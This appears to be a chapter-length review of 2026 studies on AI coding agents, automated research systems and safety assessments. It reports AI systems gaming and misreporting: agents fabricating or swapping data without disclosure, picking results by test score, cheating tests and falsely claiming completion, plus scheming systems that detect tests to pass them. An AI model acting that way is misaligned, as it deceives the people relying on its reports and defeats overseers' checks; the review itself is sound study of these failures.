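Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, give a good example, a tool that searches source code. An AI agent builds it through five requests, which the researchers call checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for an exact piece of text or for a pattern of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by structure. In the pattern `$X == $X`, for instance, `$X` can stand for any expression but must stand for the same one both times, so the pattern finds code that compares something with itself.
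4. Support another kind of structural rule, and fix matches automatically.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files as well.

The simplest code for the first request looks for filenames ending in .py and loops over the search rules, with one branch for exact text and one for character patterns. It is correct, and many reviewers would like its simplicity. For the second request, the agent can add a few more filename endings in the same place.

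The third request is harder because the program can no longer treat a file as a string of characters. It needs a parser for each language to turn code into a tree of expressions. It must also treat the languages differently, since a name such as `$X` is legal in JavaScript but not in Python. If the language-specific code is scattered through the program, the fifth request means finding and extending each of those places.

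Orlanski and colleagues show part of one agent's program after the fifth request. Most of the program's decisions had ended up in a single 117-line function, which has a branch for each kind of rule and then checks the kind again further down. No one requested that function, and each addition was probably the easiest change at the time.

The quick route keeps getting chosen because it takes less time for the request at hand. Suppose that adding a language the quick way takes ten minutes longer than adding it to a well-designed table of languages, but building the table takes 20 minutes, plus ten for each language already in the program.

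- At the second request, which adds two languages, the quick way costs 20 extra minutes and the table costs 30.
- At the fifth request, which adds three, the quick way costs 30 extra minutes and the table costs 50.

Anyone who considers one request at a time will choose the quick way twice and spend 50 extra minutes, whereas building the table at the second request would have taken 30. By the fifth request, the better design takes longer to build, and leaving things alone looks even more reasonable.

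### SlopCodeBench

The benchmark contains 36 problems like this one, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new request and its own program from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requests specify only how the program must behave, so the agent has to decide how to organise the code. It never sees the tests. Some earlier benchmarks started from code that people had written or gave the agent a clean version at each stage, so the agent did not have to deal with the consequences of its own design choices.

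Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. The first, *structural erosion*, uses cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of branches in a function plus one. Each function has a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5. Splitting the large function into five small ones could reduce the erosion to zero without removing any branches.

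The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as naming a value that the program uses only once.

The researchers tested 15 models on the Python version of the benchmark, and the table gives the scores of five. The first three columns show the percentage of checkpoints at which the program passed each set of tests, and the last two show averages over the checkpoints.

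| Model | Behaviour stated in the request | All tests for the request | All tests so far | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 28.1 | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 23.5 | 10.7 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.5 passed the most checkpoints on the strictest standard, 29 of 196 (14.8%). No model completed a whole problem. In most of GPT-5.5's failures, the program failed at least one test of the latest request. At 55 checkpoints, the program passed every test of the latest request, so a reviewer who judged only that step would have approved all 55, but at 26 of them it failed a test from an earlier request.

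Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, though the programs also got bigger. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

In one run, on a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read the options a user types. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library call with its own loop, which handles each of seven options with a nearly identical pair of branches.

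For comparison, the researchers measured up to 30 versions of each of 473 open-source Python projects. On average, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose. Its erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as the typical human project's did between sampled versions. I would put little weight on the growth figure alone, because a checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while two sampled versions of a mature project may differ in almost any way.

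Better prompts improved the code at the start, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as without them. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and oversized functions, and another told the agent to plan before writing. With the first, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. GPT-5.4 was an exception to the decline, as its code improved over the run with the first prompt. GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints on the strictest standard, 9.2% instead of 14.8%, and the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

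Nobody reviewed the agents' work between checkpoints, so the benchmark does not measure how many flaws a reviewer would have prevented. A developer watching the 117-line function grow could have told the agent to split it. The checkpoints are also larger than the requests careful developers make. The first one for the search tool, for example, requires a complete program. All 15 models date from before mid-2026.

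### Newer models and a complexity report

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran 35 of the problems on four newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. Without any guidance on quality, the models wrote final programs with an average erosion of very roughly 0.4 for Haiku and 0.8 for Luna, with the other two in between. The problem persisted in these newer models, although Claude Opus 5.5, which audited some of the runs, was not tested.

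The researchers then tried giving the agents feedback during the work. After every change, they used a program to list each altered function with a complexity above 6 and instructed the agent to bring it under that limit. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. Repeating general advice about readable code after each change helped much less for three of the four models, so most of the effect in those three came from the measurements.

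Part of this improvement comes from how erosion is measured, because agents can lower erosion by splitting large functions. When the researchers merged every function called from only one place back into its caller, 8–18% of the difference remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. But those models' programs also had 14–21% fewer branches in total. In a manual check of the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs, 17 involved dividing the code into clearly named parts that a developer could test separately.

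### Human code decays too

Lehman was writing about programs that people wrote, and the human projects in Orlanski and colleagues' sample support his claim. Of the 196 projects whose first and last versions they compared, 103 ended with more erosion. On this view, AI agents only speed up the erosion that programmers have always caused.

Faster decay could still overwhelm maintainers, so it matters how real projects have changed since AI tools became common. Orlanski and colleagues compared versions of 321 projects from before and after January 2024. Erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them and verbosity in 55%, but the median project's erosion rose by only 0.014 and its verbosity by 0.002. The comparison does not separate projects that used AI from those that did not, and ageing alone would raise erosion. Still, the shift is much smaller than the decay in the benchmark, possibly because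 maintainers reject or tidy up much of what AI tools produce.

### Whether untidy code fails more often

A more serious objection is that erosion and verbosity may not predict anything a user would notice. Orlanski and colleagues' own figures give it some support. A program's erosion was almost uncorrelated with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Erosion predicted the next checkpoint's cost slightly better (0.167), but the number of lines of code was a better predictor of cost (0.502). A high verbosity score can also reflect an ordinary choice. The Hugging Face library transformers scores 0.451, above the average for agents, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

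Chapados and colleagues' experiment is a stronger test because it changed the structure of the code and then measured the results. Removing nearly all the erosion did not detectably improve hidden-test scores. For the version that also reported untested lines, the pooled estimate on SlopCodeBench was a loss of 1.7 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1. The researchers still expect simpler code to help in programs of millions of lines, but benchmarks this small can't test that.

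In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) followed a single program for longer. Claude Opus 4.8 received sixty requests in a row, each to add or revise a business rule for registering pet owners in a veterinary clinic's web application. One version used Spring, a common Java framework in which a new rule usually adds a few lines to an existing function. The other used OfficeFloor, in which each rule becomes its own function. Each version had ten runs under each of five sets of instructions, for 6,000 changes in all.

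Without extra instructions, about 34% of the changes in the Spring version fell in one file, against 11% in the OfficeFloor version. Contrary to what the usual advice would predict, the Spring version was $0.15 cheaper per request and 48 seconds faster to change. A fresh agent that read the finished code could also identify slightly more of the Spring version's rules. These results are more believable because they went against the interest of the author, Sagenschneider, who is affiliated with OfficeFloor.

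Neither design protected the rules already in the program. Over the last twelve requests, the new rule passed its own tests at least 98% of the time in every condition. But the agent broke older rules as it added new ones, and without extra instructions, all the rules so far worked at only 27% of those checkpoints in the Spring version and 33% in the OfficeFloor version. With a second AI agent that reviewed the structure of each change but had no access to the tests, the figures were no better, at 3% and 13%.

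These percentages exaggerate how often the agent broke something, because a rule that breaks once and stays broken is counted again at every later checkpoint. There were also only ten runs per condition, and most ended up either near zero or fairly high. Even so, this is close to a direct test of premise C, that correct steps make a correct project, in which nearly every step met its own request but most of the resulting programs were wrong.

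### Starting again

A bad design matters less if AI agents can rewrite the program cheaply, because the team can throw it away. GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per checkpoint on SlopCodeBench, so building a small, five-checkpoint tool from scratch would cost about $8. Developers have also begun to move much larger programs, as in the port of Bun, which runs JavaScript, to the language Rust.

But a rewrite needs a full account of what the program must do, and after many short requests the code may be the only record. In Sagenschneider's experiment, fresh agents that read the finished programs identified only 56–69% of the sixty rules on average, depending on the version and the instructions. An agent that translated the code line by line would probably keep more of the rules, but also more of the old design. Other programs and stored data may also depend on details that nobody remembers choosing, and an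 agent that starts from scratch can't know which ones.

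## Automated research with plausible steps and invalid conclusions

Users find many of a program's faults by running it, but they can't run a research paper, and its conclusion can be wrong in two ways. If researchers report that a drug lowered blood pressure by 4 points when their records show a drop of 3, that is a step error, and a reviewer can find it by comparing the sentence with the records. If the drop really was 4 points, but every volunteer was under 30 and the researchers recommend the drug for people over 70, the numbers are right but the inference is invalid. This is a project-level flaw, and checking the numbers one at a time won't reveal it.

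### The garden of forking paths

Researchers often reach invalid conclusions because there are so many reasonable ways to analyse the same data. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new diet helps hospital patients recover, and in fact it does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. A single planned analysis therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. But the team could analyse all the patients, or only the men, the women, the under-65s or the over-65s. They could measure the length of stay or the number of readmissions, and they could adjust for patients' weight or not. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 analyses, and a careful researcher could defend any of them. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant is

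1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the real figure would be lower, though still well above 5%.

In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that researchers can have this problem even if they run only one analysis. They called it the garden of forking paths. Suppose the team looks at the data, notices that women on the diet went home sooner, and tests only the women. If the men had gone home sooner, the team would have tested them instead. Choosing whichever of two equal groups shows the larger difference gives that single test a false positive rate of about 10%, even if the team believes that the diet suits women better.

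A reviewer checking each step would see a request to test the effect on women and a correct test of it. The 5% false-positive rate holds only if the team would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, and a reviewer can't tell that from the test itself. Someone who knew about all 20 possible analyses could insist on a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%.

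### An AI scientist system, stage by stage

AI scientist systems, which use AI models to run a research project from idea to written paper, make many such choices without anyone watching. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best known, The AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research. At each stage, it makes choices that are easy to defend but can still invalidate the conclusion.

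**Idea.** The system generates ideas for experiments, searches the literature and discards any idea that is too similar to published work. The search can miss earlier work that uses different terms. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which The AI Scientist presented micro-batching, a standard way to process training data in small portions, as a new contribution. This is a step error because the system was asked for a new idea, but only someone who knows the field would catch it.

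**Experiment.** The AI Scientist writes and runs code for many versions of an experiment, carrying the best-performing version forward at each of four stages. That is sensible, but the more versions it compares, the more likely the best one won by chance. Long runs can also drift from the plan. In another case Rasheed and colleagues cite, the plan called for testing a method with several settings, but later revisions of the code tried only one, and the finished paper still described them all.

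One project aimed to train neural networks with less computing while keeping their accuracy. In the experiments, accuracy increased, but so did the amount of computing used. The system reported this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Even if all the measurements are right, they contradict that conclusion.

The system writes its paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, which include results from versions it later dropped. In one run, the final program scored 22.79 on a task about placing AI models on computer chips, but the paper reported 25.39. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) traced this better score to an experiment that measured a version of the program with one part of the method removed, to see what that part contributed.

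An automated reviewer then judges the paper. Its balanced accuracy in predicting conference decisions was 66% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, the same as one committee of human reviewers achieved in predicting another's decisions. But a reviewer who reads only the manuscript cannot count the versions the system tried and dropped. Rasheed and colleagues make a similar point about reviewer agents inside research systems, which often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they test whether the paper is consistent and miss errors made earlier in the research.

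### Choosing what to report by its test score

These cases show what can happen but not how often. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports controlled tests of The AI Scientist v2, the version that searches through many experiments, and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule, and the researchers looked for four kinds of failure.

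The first was choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets). Each system could pick four of 20 datasets. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the prompt listed the best score so far on each dataset, and 18% when the prompt didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever the order. Neither choice makes any reported number false, but this is a project-level flaw because a method that does well on easy datasets may not do well in general.

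To check for data leakage, where a method learns from the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method trained and tested properly on this data could not be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system had leaked test data into training. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Using a small dataset to try out code quickly is normal, and the scores may have been correct for the data used. The flaw was reporting them without disclosing the replacement. Agent Laboratory failed to disclose it both times, and The AI Scientist v2 failed to do so in some of its papers.

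Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose its measure of success to make its results look better. However, in 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures it was given and reported others. This is a step error because the request named the measures.

The fourth failure, choosing experiments by their test scores, matters most to the argument about reviewed steps. Machine-learning researchers keep a test set back until the end because a score on data that influenced any choice tends to be too high. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 72.7%, which is 2.7 points too high because of luck.

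Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked them from best to worst, and recorded which one each system would choose to develop or report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best results in training and validation (a separate check meant for making such choices) had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the lowest-ranked candidate, but it did so 49% of the time after the reversal gave that candidate the best test score. Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time instead of 1%, and its preference for the top-ranked candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. Each test score correctly measures one candidate's performance, but it is invalid to infer the winner's performance on new data from its score, because the system used all the scores to choose the winner.

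To test whether an AI auditor could identify flawed projects, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each kind of failure. Half were flawed, with the flaw inserted by hand where it was rare or absent. When the auditor (a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) saw only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects but also flagging 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have it. Some of the flaws were artificial, and a newer auditor might do better than this one from 2025, but no auditor can count the discarded versions without a record of them.

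### Fabricated results and thin evidence

Newer systems have produced more polished papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, for 117 in all. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 when other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. The researchers then examined every paper by hand and concluded that none met the standard of a top conference.

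They sorted the experimental problems into three kinds. The table gives the share of each agent's papers that had them.

| Agent | Paper does not match the records | Too little evidence | Experiments differ from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

The first column covers step errors, such as results that the agent invented or comparisons that it never ran. The second covers papers whose experiments were too narrow for their conclusions, for instance because they used one small dataset or a single random starting point. Those are project-level flaws, since the experiments themselves may be accurate. The third column mixes the two. An agent that skips a planned comparison has failed at one request, but the experiments it did run may all be correct.

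Codex's results are the most informative because it made few false statements, yet two in five of its papers lacked the evidence they needed. Correcting the wrong numbers in such a paper would not strengthen its conclusion. Faster chips didn't help either. When the researchers reran Codex's eight GPU topics on them, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 188 projects by another AI system, AutoSOTA, which publishes its code. They could check only 96, mostly because data or trained models were missing from the others. In 28 of the 96, the report did not match the code. The most common problems were that the code used a substantially different method from the one described (10 projects) and that test data or answers had leaked into the work (7).

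Rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of these the code didn't match the claims. One report credited an improvement in estimating treatment effects to one technique, while the code used another. The false description is an error in one step, but a reviewer can see it only by comparing two steps, as with the mismatched units of Mars Climate Orbiter. Leakage is closer to a project-level flaw, because the score is calculated correctly but no longer measures what readers think it does. Shen and colleagues also note that a project can pass their audit and still rest on a bad experimental design.

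### Good engineering and an unanswered question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error most clearly. It introduces a test called a *shadow evaluation*, in which an AI agent receives the main question of a paper that human researchers have finished but not yet made public, and works on it without access to their findings. Those researchers, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

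The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference. One was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for computing. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for practical matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors rejected both of Claude's papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

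Checks on individual steps had worked quite well. The main agent delegated work to other agents, which invented or misrepresented a result in five cases. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers. Before the experiment, seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick its results, but the researchers found no significant cheating. The agent tended to abandon its more exciting claims when the evidence went against them.

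The conclusions were still unsound. In the study of data tables, the agent tried six ways of using the model's internal signals to detect unfamiliar data. None worked well, and it concluded that no such method could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Even if all six negative results were accurate, they would be very little evidence about a seventh method. The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection among many other comments, and the agent treated it much like the minor ones. That reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in any round of revision. The agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, when it needed to rethink the project.

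Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, and the agent working on personas settled on an approach after about five hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration. Each decision, such as dropping an idea after a failed test, looked reasonable at the time. But the tests were small and the agent always started with its most ambitious idea, so it kept discarding its best ideas on weak evidence.

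Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. The design also gave the agent no option to report that it had failed, which may have pushed it towards a negative-results paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that this could have affected their design and interpretation. They repeated the data-tables study with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, its maker's own software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent did better in using real data that had changed over time, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments that were too small. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

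### Tracing claims to their evidence

One response to these failures is to link every claim in a paper to its evidence. Meng and colleagues, at Google Cloud, call this a *chain of evidence*. Each citation must lead to a real publication that supports the sentence, each number must match a recorded result, and each description of a method must match the code that carries it out. A conclusion must follow from claims that have met these conditions. Their AI scientist system, ScientistOne, attaches a source to each claim as it writes and checks the finished draft against those sources.

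They then audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, all on the same five computer-systems problems.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
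| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The developers of the winning system ran this contest and designed it around what their system does well. They had to rewrite much of The AI Scientist v2's instructions to suit the tasks, and they advise against comparing that system's rule-breaking and method scores with those of the other systems. Some mismatched scores had ordinary causes, such as a missing file when the auditors reran a program. The invented references are harder to dismiss, because people checked the flagged cases by hand.

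Most of the table records step errors, such as a nonexistent reference, which is wrong whatever the rest of the paper contains. But in four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures on scores, the paper contained a real result from the wrong stage of the project, as with 25.39 and 22.79. In DeepScientist's single failure, the number was correct but the paper misinterpreted it. The task was to keep costs low, but the paper treated higher scores as better, so the worst result, 1035.1, appeared to be the best.

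The audit doesn't separately check whether a paper's conclusion follows from its results, so it leaves out the most important project-level flaw. There is some evidence that this omission matters in practice. An automated reviewer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, more than for any other system, but rejected the other nine even though nearly all their numbers and references were traceable. Across the 75 papers, its most common complaints were that they lacked comparisons with published methods and measured a stand-in for the real goal, and neither problem would make a claim fail a tracing check.

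Rasheed and colleagues suggest recording evidence against each claim as well as evidence for it. Four measures would then show how many claims have evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the system discloses contradictions, and how much effort checking takes. This would help when a paper cites one real study in its favour and ignores three against it, though weighing many studies together is a separate problem. For now, outsiders often lack the records for either kind of tracing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

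### Successes, and the faults of human research

AI scientist systems have also had papers accepted. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop with the organisers' permission. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team had selected the most promising ideas and drafts by hand, but nobody edited the papers. Kirgis and colleagues mention a second system, Zochi, whose paper was accepted at the main ACL 2025 conference on language technology, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

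These acceptances are weak evidence that the conclusions were valid. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three papers of average quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewers also disagree a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Yamada and colleagues thought that none of their three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

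Discoveries that someone can test directly are better evidence. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, the clearest successes come from systems that pair a language model with an automatic check. FunSearch, for example, has a model write programs, runs them, and keeps those that score well, and it has produced new results in mathematics. The check applies to the result, so it doesn't matter how many versions failed first. The best solutions from both ScientistOne and DeepScientist beat human experts on all five of Meng and colleagues' tasks, but only a third of DeepScientist's papers described its methods accurately. A working program can come with a misleading paper, so each needs its own check.

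Human researchers also take forking paths, and some of the best evidence of this comes from AI agents. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), agents re-examined 324 finance and accounting papers. Each paper used one of 13 natural experiments, events such as a new law that affected some firms and not others. The typical paper involved 26 choices about data and methods. For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce the main result, and then re-estimated it under many combinations of defensible choices (a *multiverse analysis*). They ran 62,409 analyses in all. An auditing agent locked the list of choices and the statistical test before any agent ran an alternative, and no agent checked its own work.

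The agents reproduced 42% of the main results that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, only 25% of the defensible analyses supported such a claim at the 10% significance level, though 68% found an effect in the claimed direction. In 16% of papers, whether the claim held up depended on a single analysis choice. Among the reproduced results, the claim survived in 81% of cases when the agents kept the original choices, 64% when they changed one and 47% when they changed three or more.

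Forking paths would produce that pattern, but it also has innocent explanations. A real effect can lose significance when an alternative analysis adds noise, and authors may have chosen their methods because those were the best ones. The agents had the authors' data or code for only 20 papers and may have made mistakes when rebuilding the rest. Gao and Xiao don't think a credible result has to survive every reasonable analysis.

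Their results do mean the failure rates of AI-written papers need a human baseline, and nobody seems to have measured one with the same checks. Zhang, Shen and Meng and their colleagues inspected the code and records of AI-written papers only. Researchers could apply the multiverse method to both human-written and AI-written papers, and AI has made it practical. In an earlier project that Gao and Xiao cite, human teams took an average of 13 working days to reproduce one article and test its robustness, even with the original data and code.

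## Sound findings added up into a wrong overall judgement

Even if every study in a project is sound and states its uncertainty correctly, someone can still draw too confident a conclusion from all of them together. Suppose five newspapers accurately repeat one news agency's report that a bridge has closed. A reader who counts them as five independent reports will be too confident that it has. Research can fail in the same way when studies that depend on the same source are counted as independent evidence.

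### Five passed tests

Suppose a team has five tests of whether an AI system is safe. A safe system passes each test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, and the team's system passes all five. One pass favours safety by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1. If the tests are independent, so that for a safe or an unsafe system the result of one test says nothing about the others, five passes favour safety by

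3^5 = 243 to 1.

Now suppose the tests may share a defect. Perhaps they all contain some clue that lets the AI recognise a test, so that even an unsafe system behaves well and passes. If there is a 10% chance of such a defect, the chances of five passes are

- for a safe system, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.631
- for an unsafe system, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.102

so the passes favour safety by only about 6 to 1. If the team had thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the remaining chance that it is unsafe is 14%, not 0.4%.

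The team can make this mistake even if every test report includes a warning about the problem. Suppose each report correctly gives a 10% chance that its test doesn't work. One pass then favours safety by 0.91 / 0.37, or about 2.5 to 1. An assessor who takes every warning into account, but assumes that each test's chance of not working is independent of the others, multiplies the ratios for five passes and gets 90 to 1. Checking each report separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each warning is accurate.

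The table gives the odds in favour of safety if the system passes every test. It shows that more tests of the same kind don't raise those odds much.

| Tests passed | Independent tests | 1% chance of a shared defect | 10% chance of a shared defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 35 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 13 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

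The odds that the system is safe eventually fall because even a safe system should fail about two tests in 20, so a perfect score starts to suggest a shared defect. If safe systems never failed, the odds would keep rising, but a 10% chance of a shared defect would still keep them below 10 to 1 however many tests the team ran.

### The case against trusting automated safety research

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could make this kind of mistake while studying how to make other AI systems safe. They imagine a developer using each generation of agents to do research on the next. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that events given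 a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. The developer deploys the new agents only if the estimated risk is low, and those agents then help assess their successors.

Bowkis and colleagues start from the premise that nobody can produce this estimate without doing tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can do some tasks well without clear criteria, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. But nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. A safety assessment involves at least two tasks that lack clear criteria and that people tend to judge badly. First, researchers can't put a powerful AI somewhere it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and must judge how much these reveal.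 Second, they must combine findings whose uncertainties are related.

The paper concludes from this that some errors will go undetected, whether people or AI agents trained on human feedback do the research. It distinguishes *output-level failures*, in which a finding is wrong, from *aggregation-level failures*, in which the findings are right but are combined wrongly. Its example of the latter is ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

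Papers can be related because the agents that wrote them share training, because their reviewers share biases, or because the projects share methods. Comparing them two at a time may not reveal the connection. Suppose that either exactly one of three experiments is flawed or all three are, and that the four possible cases are equally likely. Each experiment is flawed half the time, and any two are both flawed a quarter of the time, as they would be if the flaws were independent. But all three are also flawed a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as independence would imply. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed AI systems couldn't do this becomes unreliable.

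The last part of the argument is that errors are harder to spot in AI-made research than in human research, for five reasons:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as naming a file scheming_test.py and so revealing the test to the model taking it.
- Agents share model weights, training data and training methods, which makes their findings more correlated.
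- Agents produce more research, so there are more connections between findings to overlook.
- Some of their arguments may be beyond what people can follow.

Only the points about correlation and volume bear directly on aggregation. The others mostly make each finding harder to judge, which is a problem for premise A, that reviewers judge short outputs correctly. The measurements Bowkis and colleagues cite also concern single outputs. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. For aggregation, they give the hypothetical example of the ten papers and recommend testing how well agents combine predictions about related events.

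### Whether AI findings are more alike than human ones

AI models often make the same mistakes in code, but it is less clear that their research findings are more alike than people's. The largest comparison, in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), is of research ideas. Tang and Yang used five research systems, each running on five language models, to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 areas of science. They then measured how far apart the ideas in each area were in meaning. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from two different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570 on average.

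That gap is modest, and similar ideas don't necessarily contain the same errors. The setup may explain part of it, because the AI began from five related papers each time, though most of the systems could search for more. On the other hand, GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of ideas, and the other four models were fairly small open ones.

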